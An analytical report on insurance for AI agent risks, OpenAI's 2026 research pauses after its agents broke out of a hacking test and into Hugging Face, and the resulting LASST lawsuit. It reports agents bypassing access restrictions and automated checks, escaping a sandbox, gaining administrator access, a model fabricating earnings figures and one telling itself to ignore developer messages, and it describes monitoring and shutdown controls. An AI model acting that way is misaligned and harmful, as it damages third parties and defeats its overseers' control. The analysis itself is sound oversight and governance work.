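Munich Re and several start-ups, including Armilla, Corgi, Mayflower Specialty and Embroker, now sell separate AI liability policies. PYMNTS, again citing The Information, reports limits of $2 million to $50 million and premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. The hypothetical $4 million loss would fall within many of these limits. If that loss had a 1% chance of happening each year, the fair premium would be $40,000 before the insurer's expenses, so a policy that costs a few hundred dollars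 either covers a much smaller risk or has broad exclusions.

Sellers of AI cover differ in how closely they examine the AI. In 2018, Munich Re began insuring vendors' promises about how well their models perform. With such a policy, the insurer first measures how often the model is right, then pays if its performance falls below an agreed level. Armilla's first policy, launched with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025, used a similar test. These policies give vendors a reason to keep their models accurate, but they suit image-labelling systems better than agents, because an agent can cause rare disasters that barely affect its average performance.

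The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that combines insurance with auditing, comes closest to testing an agent's permissions. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Companies must restrict unsafe tool calls (commands an agent uses to act on other software) and have an outside party test the restrictions. AIUC requires repeated testing because a new model or tool can change the result. If an insurer makes AIUC-1 certification a condition of cover, the company has to narrow its agent's permissions or go without the policy.

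Testudo planned its policy for companies that use other firms' models, for instance in customer service chatbots, and promised no invasive, time-consuming audits. It offers reports on a customer's exposure and tracks AI lawsuits. An insurer selling such a policy pays for harm but learns little about what an agent can delete, so any restraint on agents has to come from the premium.

Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, aims to monitor every agent a company runs, block harmful actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026). An insurer that can block a command no longer has to rely on the customer's answers to a questionnaire. But Harbor was still raising its early funding in October 2026, and nobody outside the company can yet tell how often its system blocks the right commands.

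### A deleted database under three policies

Suppose an AI agent at a small software company deletes the company's production database and, unlike in the Replit case, nobody can restore it. The company spends $300,000 rebuilding its records, loses $200,000 in sales and owes its customers $500,000 for their lost business. It has a general liability policy, a cyber policy that covers accidental failures, and a specialist policy for AI liability, each with a $50,000 deductible. The amounts are invented, and the table ignores the waiting period before payments for lost sales begin.

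| Loss | General liability | Cyber | Specialist AI liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding records, $300,000 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Lost sales, $200,000 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Customers' claims, $500,000 | Not covered | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
| Payment after deductible | $0 | $450,000 | $450,000 |

Even before the AI exclusions, a general liability insurer would have paid nothing to a company whose AI agent deleted data. The policy does not cover the company's own costs, and the ISO form has for many years excluded electronic data from its definition of tangible property and barred claims for loss of data. The AI exclusion CG 40 47 makes a difference when AI contributes to physical harm, such as an accident caused by a wrong structural calculation, or to an advertisement that defames someone.

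The cyber policy is more useful, but whether it pays depends on what caused the loss. A basic policy covers harm done by intruders, and an agent using a valid token, as PocketOS's agent did, is not an intruder. Many insurers also cover a "system failure", meaning an accidental outage, though they could argue that an outage caused by an agent's deliberate command isn't accidental. Jones Day (2026) says cyber or property policies may cover business interruption involving AI, and gives a failed logistics platform as an example. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* calls cyber policies the most stable source of AI cover for now. Cyber insurers could still add exclusions, and PYMNTS cites a Financial Times report that some were moving to cap what they pay for AI losses.

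A technology company's professional liability policy would usually cover the customers' claims. If that policy had an exclusion like Berkley's, the company would need specialist cover. Testudo's planned policy would have covered other people's financial losses from negligent errors "arising from AI outputs". A deletion command is technically an output, but a lawyer would want the policy to say so. The policy described only claims by other people, so it would not have paid to rebuild the company's own records.

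With both the cyber and the specialist policy, the company bears $100,000 of the $1 million loss, so its share in the decision rule, s, is 0.1. With general liability alone, it bears the whole loss and s is 1. Fenwick warns of a "gap risk" in which each policy covers only part of an event and the exclusions overlap. A company could easily believe it is insured because it holds three policies, and give its agents more permissions than it would if it understood the policies.

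### Whether exclusions changed permissions

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of agents' permissions before and after an insurer added an exclusion. The available evidence suggests that many companies did not notice the new exclusions. Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies insurers with evidence about AI risks, told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, that businesses had lost protection "unbeknownst to them" and often without notice. She has a product to sell and gave no count of affected companies. But Rosanes offers a plausible explanation for the building industry, where small firms have no risk manager and rely on a broker to spot new clauses.

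Professional advice has also focused on finding other cover. Fenwick suggests that customers review all their policies together, negotiate custom wording, or set up their own insurance company to fill gaps. It also recommends an inventory of how the business uses AI. That might lead someone to question an agent's access, but Fenwick does not recommend reducing it. PYMNTS reports a law firm's suggestion that customers strengthen their AI governance. Neither source cites a company that withdrew a permission because an insurer had stopped covering it.

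Exclusions can discourage companies from keeping detailed records. If an exclusion is as broad as "in any way involving" AI, a log that traces a loss to an agent helps the insurer refuse the claim. The company must still answer its insurer truthfully, but it has less reason to keep such a log. An insurer could reverse that incentive by promising to pay if the log showed proper controls.

Cyber insurance is the best precedent for the optimistic view. Insurers once paid for hacking losses under policies that did not mention them, then added exclusions and sold separate cover. At first they asked customers fairly little about their security. After ransomware claims surged around 2020, they raised prices and began to require controls such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login).

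Insurers also enforced their security conditions. In 2022 Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the firm had claimed to protect its servers with multi-factor authentication but used it only for its firewall. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. If an insurer asked whether any AI agent could delete a production database without approval, a finance officer would have a strong reason to check with the engineers before answering.

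Cyber insurers learned from many similar claims which controls to demand, but AI insurers have far fewer claims to learn from. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that only deploy AI rarely appear. An underwriter can learn little from deepfakes and copyright disputes about the chance that a coding agent will find an access token with broad permissions.

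Cyber insurers' existing questionnaires may not help them much in assessing AI risks. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 and judged that no standard cyber control would have helped in 329 of them, or 92%, and that some would have helped partly in the other 28. She argues that checking identities, fixing known flaws and looking for malicious activity do not reveal whether an authorised AI system has made a good decision.

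That result applies less to agents than it appears to, because her sample covers AI incidents in general, including harmful and discriminatory outputs, which no password policy could prevent. Least privilege is an ordinary security principle, and a token limited to managing web domains would have saved PocketOS's database. Insurers could ask about agents' permissions now, without waiting for advances in AI safety research.

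The market for AI cover is also less complete than the early cyber insurance market was. Businesses could already buy cyber insurance when insurers first excluded cyber losses from general liability policies, but Trades Coverage found no state-licensed insurer selling a separate product that restored the AI cover contractors had lost. The Insuraviews presenters expect insurers to divide AI exclusions into blanket ones and ones that preserve cover for disclosed, auditable uses. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that insurers should reward good management instead of excluding AI. Insurers would then act much more as the argument from corporate caution requires. For now, the exclusions seem mostly to have moved losses onto companies without changing what those companies let their AI agents do.

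### What cover AI developers have

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. One person put the figure much lower, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025), but everyone agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible losses from the lawsuits against the company. Kalinich, whose firm worked for OpenAI, said insurers did not have enough capacity to cover companies that provide models.

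OpenAI considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims itself and discussed creating a captive, an insurance company that a business owns to cover its own risks. It still seems interested, since the job description in its *Head of Insurance and Risk Management* includes leading an evaluation of captives and building a programme that covers "emerging AI-related exposures". Self-insurance should encourage care because the developer bears a large share of its own losses, but it also means that no outside insurer has a financial reason to question how the developer runs its agents.

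In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for a planned share sale, Anthropic warned investors that a single insurer, or the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The warning is evidence that Anthropic does not expect insurers to pay for the worst outcomes. It is not a forecast, though, because companies list even unlikely risks in these filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits.

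*Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not fully cover Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It also reports that Anthropic has given some uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses. These could make Anthropic pay for some harm that would otherwise fall on its customers.

An insurer would have little leverage over a company as rich as Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the filing that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, more than 400 times the $300 million that is the highest figure reported for OpenAI's cover. If the yearly chance of a full claim were 1%, $300 million of cover would be worth about $3 million a year to a company that could afford the loss. A developer that expected research autonomy to bring in $1 billion a year would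 give up the policy rather than the autonomy. Mowshowitz describes automating AI research as Anthropic's core business plan, one the company says it must carry out to avoid losing to its rivals.

Directors' and officers' insurance could be an exception. Shareholders can sue directors personally, and few people would join the board of a large public company without this cover. An insurer could therefore ask for evidence that the board supervises research agents, and an AI developer's directors would find an exclusion like Berkley's very hard to accept. Sellers reports that Anthropic disclosed rising costs for this cover in its filing. The increase may have as much to do with becoming a public company as with AI, and a higher price alone would not restrict any agent.

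No insurer appears to have said publicly that it examines an AI developer's internal research, or that cover depends on how much autonomy the research agents have. Testudo said at its launch that it would not yet insure generative AI developers. Property insurers cover data centres, but Kenneally points out that insuring a building differs from insuring what it produces. Liability insurers normally hear of an accident when somebody makes or threatens a claim, so they might never learn of a research agent that escapes its test environment without harming an outsider. OpenAI's job description for its future head of insurance includes assessing new products, partnerships, acquisitions, international expansion and large infrastructure investments, but does not mention research.

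## OpenAI's research pauses after the Hugging Face incident

Insurers may never hear about accidents in an AI developer's research, but the public learned a good deal about OpenAI's in 2026. The company paused parts of its research several times that year because its agents had done things nobody had authorised. The first pause came before any scandal, and the others came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

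### The first pause

OpenAI had trained a general-purpose model to work by itself for very long periods, and announced around May that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. The company allowed limited, monitored internal use of the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but that this one often kept trying.

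In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system. The contest's instructions were to post on a public code site, so the model spent an hour getting past the restriction on outside access and posted there instead. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other entrants had already seen the method and used it in a string of record-setting entries. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When an automatic check blocked the attempt, the model worked around the check and told the user it was doing so.

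OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from these failures, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that evaluates a whole session instead of one action at a time. The monitor can pause the agent and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have shut down every program the agent could reach on its machine if it hadn't timed out.

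OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before it described the episode on 20 July. It had seen no serious breach since and was adjusting the safeguards to interrupt people less.

This pause is the best evidence in the OpenAI case for the argument from corporate caution. Although there was no known victim or public outcry, the company temporarily gave up a model that had just produced a celebrated result. It gave up little, however, because the model was still in restricted use and few staff can have depended on it. The account comes entirely from OpenAI and gives no dates for the pause.

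OpenAI did not extend the new safeguards to the rest of its research. In its first notice of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI (2026) said it had intentionally left them off the test that led to the break-in because the test was meant to measure hacking ability.

### The break-in

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must find and exploit a weakness in software. OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the protections that normally stop them from attempting risky hacking. It relied on an isolated environment with no direct internet access to contain them.

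OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how that failed in July, when agents got out of the test environment and onto the internet. They shared discoveries on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems and searched other companies' computers for the test's answers. They broke into Hugging Face's production systems, ran code on dozens of servers and obtained limited private data. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, the large groups of linked computers on which it trains and tests models.

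An independent investigation by the research institute METR found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents gained nothing by it. Most already had the answer the test asked for, but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The same persistence that had made the earlier model valuable in mathematics kept agents working on test problems that may have had no solution.

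### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. An internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the on-call responders advised that stopping the run "was not required".

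On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out a shared internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and found that agents had obtained administrator access to it. The company fixed the weaknesses it knew about and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. A day later, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's investigators didn't connect the break-in to their own agents until 20 July, after another alert. OpenAI disclosed the connection publicly on 21 July.

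Until 8 July, most of the known damage was to OpenAI's own systems, so its share of the loss, s in the decision rule, was close to 1. A company acting on the rule should have been careful, but OpenAI let one run continue and interrupted its hacking tests for about two days. This was partly because the leaders handling the July outage did not know how the agents were using the message board, although an internal team had seen some of this six weeks earlier. The rule depends on whoever grants a permission having a reasonable estimate of p, the chance of a harmful act, and at OpenAI the evidence that p was high never reached the people making the decision.

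### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI paused much more work after 20 July. Some pauses affected inference (running a trained model), and others affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Before July | Internal access to the long-running model | Limited access restored with a new monitor |
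| From 20 July | ExploitGym, and frontier models in research clusters on jobs that could run code or use internet tools | Other jobs resumed one by one under new controls; ExploitGym was still off in the August report |
| By 25 July | All training and use of the research model behind most of the break-in | Model files moved to restricted storage |
| 7 August | Work on the upcoming model Astra that missed stricter security requirements | Jobs resumed as they met the requirements |
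| Two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs continued |
| Announced 18 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Frontier training resumed without live internet access |

The August announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), attributed the slowdown to the break-in and to preliminary evidence that Astra might have "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal.

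OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, attributes the September pause to a single trigger, a research model gaining limited internet access. Agents had done much the same in May, but that did not lead to a pause.

OpenAI kept operating through all of these pauses. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that work on customer products and other research continued in August. Some of Astra's training and evaluation already met the new security requirements and could continue. When OpenAI moved paused jobs into the new environments, it put safety and alignment research first.

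### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote that its new security requirements had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no amount. Experts told Fortune in early August that the computing used to investigate the break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That range excludes staff time, lawyers, rebuilt systems and lost research, so the full cost was probably much higher.

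Monitoring is likely to be the larger expense over time. OpenAI estimated that it takes roughly 20% as much computing as the inference being monitored, though this varies widely from job to job. At that rate, a developer that spends $1 billion a year running models on monitored tasks would spend about $200 million more to monitor them. The 20% applies only to monitored work, and some of OpenAI's work is outside the requirement.

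Suppose research autonomy is worth $1 billion a year to a developer, the figure used earlier for the decision rule, and the developer loses all of that benefit during a pause. Pauses of two weeks in summer and 12 days in autumn would then cost about $71 million. This is several times the estimate for the investigation, but only 7% of a year's benefit. It excludes any loss from a rival getting ahead during the pauses.

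Under the same assumptions, spending $200 million a year on monitoring would not come close to making the developer give up research autonomy. With a 1% yearly chance of a harmful act, the developer would still grant the permission unless it would bear a loss of more than $80 billion, compared with $100 billion without the monitoring cost. The 1% is probably too low for small breaches, which OpenAI's agents committed repeatedly, but most of those breaches caused only small losses.

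### The rules since then

The November rules cover three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage. Frontier training has no live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI can also cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

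A person still has to order the pause. Under the procedure OpenAI announced in August, the monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of flagging something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep running for about an hour after being flagged. The procedure would be far too slow for an accident like the one at PocketOS, but it could have helped against the Hugging Face break-in, which took days.

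The more important change may be that responders now need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it and didn't find one. How long this lasts will depend partly on the number of false alarms, because people who keep pausing expensive experiments for nothing tend to look for ways to avoid it. OpenAI eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases.

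OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the break-in to make the monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, so a fairer test would be an incident that it had not used to improve them. It is more telling that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure in the same test when they had the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI gives ChatGPT customers. Stix and colleagues had warned about this gap between internal and customer safeguards, and at OpenAI it was large enough to matter.

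OpenAI has also begun to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to build or use. Engineers already write them for aircraft and nuclear power stations. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during the second pause, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because OpenAI could not yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. A less rigorous document may still help, because somebody has to write down why a run is safe before it starts, but it leaves the company considerable freedom to decide how much evidence is enough.

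Isolation needs constant testing too. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that the company had used its strongest models to attack the boundaries of its research systems. The models found new ways out, including routes to the internet.

### Disclosure deadlines

In September OpenAI set itself deadlines for telling the public about misbehaving models. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that any employee can now flag a suspected case. OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which will generally involve other companies, will take longer. An employee who thinks a case should be public but is overruled can take it to senior leaders.

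The Hugging Face break-in would presumably have gone on the slower track, so the fixed deadlines do not apply to the kind of accident outsiders most need to hear about. OpenAI may issue an early notice in such cases, but legal and security obligations can delay the details.

OpenAI announced six further incidents along with the deadlines. In some, models had uploaded files to public websites without asking. One model searched for other people's exposed access keys and, when it couldn't get the data it needed, made up a company's earnings. Another wrote itself notes that included instructions to ignore the developer's messages. The public learned of the earliest incident, from the previous October, about 11 months after it happened. Some of these cases would have made embarrassing headlines by themselves. OpenAI published them voluntarily, at a time when the public already knew about something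 much worse.

### Which brake acted

OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That is hard to accept for the first steps, because OpenAI took them before it concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It reached that conclusion on the night of 6 August, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI was already restricting its research systems "at the cost of research velocity" on 21 July. On 5 August, a member of its technical staff said at a security conference that the company had begun "consciously slowing down research", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

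The two-week pause in reinforcement learning probably also began before that conclusion. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense on 18 August, so if it was over by then, it had started by 4 August. Early results from Astra may have been circulating inside OpenAI, but the formal finding can't have been the original cause.

The finding led OpenAI to pause Astra work that fell short of its new requirements and to extend monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI acted on the possibility rather than waiting for firmer evidence. Its written policy mattered because the *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the Critical level, even if the company never plans to release it. Few other company policies on agents cover internal use so extensively.

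The break-in and the Astra finding are also more closely connected than OpenAI's announcements suggest. According to the technical report, on 19 July another unreleased model from Astra's family regained administrator access to OpenAI's systems, using material that earlier agents had left behind. Although Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI therefore had direct evidence of what related models might do before it finished testing Astra.

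Harm to an outside firm clearly changed OpenAI's response. The company paused hacking tests for two days after agents took over an internal service in early July, but imposed weeks of restrictions after agents broke into Hugging Face. The second episode was also more serious, and by then OpenAI understood the first one better, so harm to an outside firm may not explain the whole difference. Hugging Face did not press for damages at the time. In the July notice, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its help, though he later told Fortune that watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI involved outside lawyers in its response from early on, which suggests that it took legal risk seriously. California sued in November, after both pauses had ended.

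The effect of publicity on OpenAI's decision to pause is almost impossible to separate from the effect of the harm, because Hugging Face had announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. OpenAI could hardly have hidden its role, since Hugging Face's investigators had already found the address of one of OpenAI's servers. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026) ranked the episode among the most consequential shocks in AI's history. Publicity on that scale gives any company a reason to stop visibly. The immediate shutdowns would have made sense without publicity, because OpenAI had to remove agents from its own systems. Publicity more likely influenced the longer pauses and how much OpenAI published about them.

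Formal political pressure came too late to explain the first measures. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on August 24, according to CyberScoop. By then OpenAI had announced the two-week pause. It had also voluntarily told the White House about the delay to Astra while federal officials were working out how to evaluate models before release. A company in that position might well pause partly to influence the coming rules. OpenAI described the pause as "pacing", echoing a public letter in which safety experts urged countries to coordinate a slowdown.

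The best explanation for the summer pauses is therefore that the break-in caused them and the Astra finding made them stricter. The September pause is harder to explain. The breach was smaller, but OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 12 days, a much stronger response than it gave to similar warnings in May and June. Its new rules may have worked as intended, or it may have feared the damage from a second incident like the one at Hugging Face so soon after the first.

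### What the agents got back

OpenAI restored only some of its research agents' old permissions. It cut off their live internet access during frontier training and removed or restricted shared services that many of them had used. These are access controls, like Replit's separation of test and live databases.

The agents can still run code and work for long periods inside the new boundaries, which preserves most of the value of research autonomy. The rules mainly govern what an agent can reach, how OpenAI monitors it and when staff stop it, so they seem to leave a closely monitored agent free to choose its own experiments. OpenAI also expects models "to soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". If that happens, OpenAI's response to the agents' escape will include giving other agents more responsibility.

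Like Replit, OpenAI made conditions safer before it let its agents resume work, which partly fits the argument from corporate caution. But the agents had just failed in a testing environment and had not earned their permissions by proving reliable. The company responded mainly with a stronger environment, along with more training to make the agents behave.

### Who decided that research could resume

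OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical. It also decided which jobs met its new requirements and when each pause could end. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The same bodies reviewed the response to the break-in.

Outsiders had a smaller role. The security company CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's account of the break-in, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their own investigation of the agents' behaviour. The public therefore had more independent evidence about the accident than about the later decision to resume training.

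The same difficulty arose in late September, when OpenAI held back a new model over concerns about whether it stayed within its authorised scope and reported accurately to users. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but said such choices "should not solely depend on the company's voluntary process". Denis Newman-Griffis, of the University of Sheffield, was less impressed, arguing that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less changes, and that governments should set enforceable limits.

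Competition makes a voluntary pause harder to repeat. Anthropic had once committed to pausing if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew the commitment in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if others carried on. OpenAI paused anyway, which counts against the view that no leading developer will slow down alone. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, OpenAI has since said the pause hurt its competitive position and proposed that all developers pass shared safety checks before building more capable systems. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify the threshold or what a developer would have to show to pass.

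## The lawsuit over OpenAI's research agents

On 29 September 2026, while OpenAI's September pause was still in force, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face break-in. It asked the court to take some decisions about OpenAI's agents away from the company. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) says that, according to CNBC, this appeared to be the first public case to seek to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems.

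LASST specialises in impact litigation, meaning lawsuits intended to change how an industry behaves. According to a speaker notice from the Berkman Klein Center, LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, helped win concessions from OpenAI during its restructuring. LASST was not a victim of the hack, so it has to rely on an indirect legal argument.

### How the claim works

Section 502 of California's Penal Code, the state's computer crime law, applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. The computer's owner can sue for compensation. LASST did not own the computers, so it sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private plaintiff who has lost money or property challenge a business practice that breaks another law. The Unfair Competition Law doesn't provide for damages, and LASST didn't ask for any.

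The complaint is on LASST's website, and Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) gives a detailed account of it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's computers without permission, took data and introduced a "computer contaminant".
2. OpenAI knowingly caused this, because it switched off the hacking safeguards and set the agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended.
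3. OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying that the agents acted autonomously, because section 1714.46 of the Civil Code bars that defence.
4. The break-in was therefore an unlawful business practice, and responding to it cost LASST staff time.
5. The court should order OpenAI not to do it again.

LASST also makes a broader claim that does not depend on the computer crime law. It argues that making outsiders bear the harm from unsafe decisions is itself an unfair business practice, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026).

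OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the break-in was serious but called the suit "completely without merit". The company does not appear to have published a fuller legal answer, and no court appears to have ruled on the suit by early December 2026. In California, a defendant's first move is often a demurrer, which argues that the plaintiff would have no claim even if every allegation were true.

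### Whether OpenAI acted knowingly

LASST can probably show that OpenAI itself accessed Hugging Face's computers. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit treated an agent as a tool and its user as the one who accesses the site. OpenAI both built and ran these agents. California's courts don't have to follow that ruling, but its reasoning helps LASST.

Knowledge is harder to prove, because no employee told an agent to enter Hugging Face. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* raises this problem under the federal hacking law, which requires intent, whereas California's law requires only knowledge. Under the Penal Code, a defendant must know the relevant facts but need not know that the conduct is illegal. OpenAI would presumably have had to know that its agents were getting into other people's computers. Whitmer is also one of the lawyers in a later suit against several AI developers.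 In that suit, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) states that OpenAI did not discover the July incident until days afterwards, and OpenAI's lawyers will no doubt quote this to argue that the company lacked knowledge.

According to Lotz, LASST answers that OpenAI's staff acted "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Courts usually find wilful blindness when someone strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it. LASST can point out that an internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May, and that responders let a suspicious run continue in late June. OpenAI then restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, days after finding that agents had taken control of an internal service. LASST says the attack on Hugging Face was under way on 10 July.

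OpenAI could reply that this shows carelessness at most. It fixed the weaknesses it knew about before restarting the tests, which a company trying to stay ignorant would be unlikely to do. Agents can also reach the internet without breaking into anyone's computer. The people handling the July outage did not know what the team in May had seen. A company is usually responsible for what its employees learn at work, but courts disagree about whether they can combine what several employees knew when no single person knew all of it.

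OpenAI has the stronger argument on the public evidence. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, a commentator's post, asks whether the conduct was criminal recklessness, since OpenAI had co-authored a paper predicting this kind of behaviour. Recklessness seems the more accurate word, but section 502 requires knowledge. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, identifies a similar gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 and questions whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that causes such harm is an offence.

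LASST might still survive a demurrer, because the judge would have to assume that its factual allegations are true. It could then demand internal documents about the decision to restart the tests, which might show that somebody knew more than OpenAI has said. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a public store of software code, in May, but the attack became known only after July. If an engineer noticed it at the time, LASST's claim would be much stronger.

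The claim would also be stronger after another break-in. OpenAI has told California's attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. With that record, OpenAI could not easily say it did not know its agents might enter other people's systems.

Section 1714.46 removes a defence, but LASST must still prove every part of the offence, including knowledge. The section also covers AI alleged to have harmed "the plaintiff", but the agents hacked Hugging Face, not LASST. To use the section, LASST would have to count its own lost staff time as the harm.

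### Whether LASST can sue

According to Bot Mutiny, LASST says its staff spent dozens of hours explaining the break-in to regulators, civil society groups and the public instead of working on other projects. The staff had given three briefings by the time LASST sued.

The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, in *California Medical Association v. Aetna*. The association had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy on referrals. The court held that an organisation can sue if a practice threatens its existing mission and it spends resources in response, not counting those spent on the lawsuit itself. Federal courts are stricter, and in 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that a group can't gain the right to sue just by spending money to oppose something.

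OpenAI's best reply is that LASST normally briefs people about dangerous AI, so the break-in gave it work to do and took nothing away from it. LASST also exists largely to bring lawsuits, so it is hard to separate the time it spent studying the break-in from the time it spent preparing to sue. The medical association was helping its own members deal with a policy that affected them directly, while LASST's connection to Hugging Face is looser. Even so, the 2023 decision gives LASST a reasonable chance, especially if its time records show hours spent on the briefings separately from hours spent on the case.

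Causation raises a similar difficulty. LASST has good evidence that OpenAI's decisions led to the hack, because such attacks were far rarer in OpenAI's own tests under the setup it gives ChatGPT customers. OpenAI could blame the leaked Hugging Face credentials that its agents used, but a victim's poor security seldom excuses whoever broke in. The link between the hack and the hours LASST lost is weaker, because LASST chose to spend that time.

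### What a court could order

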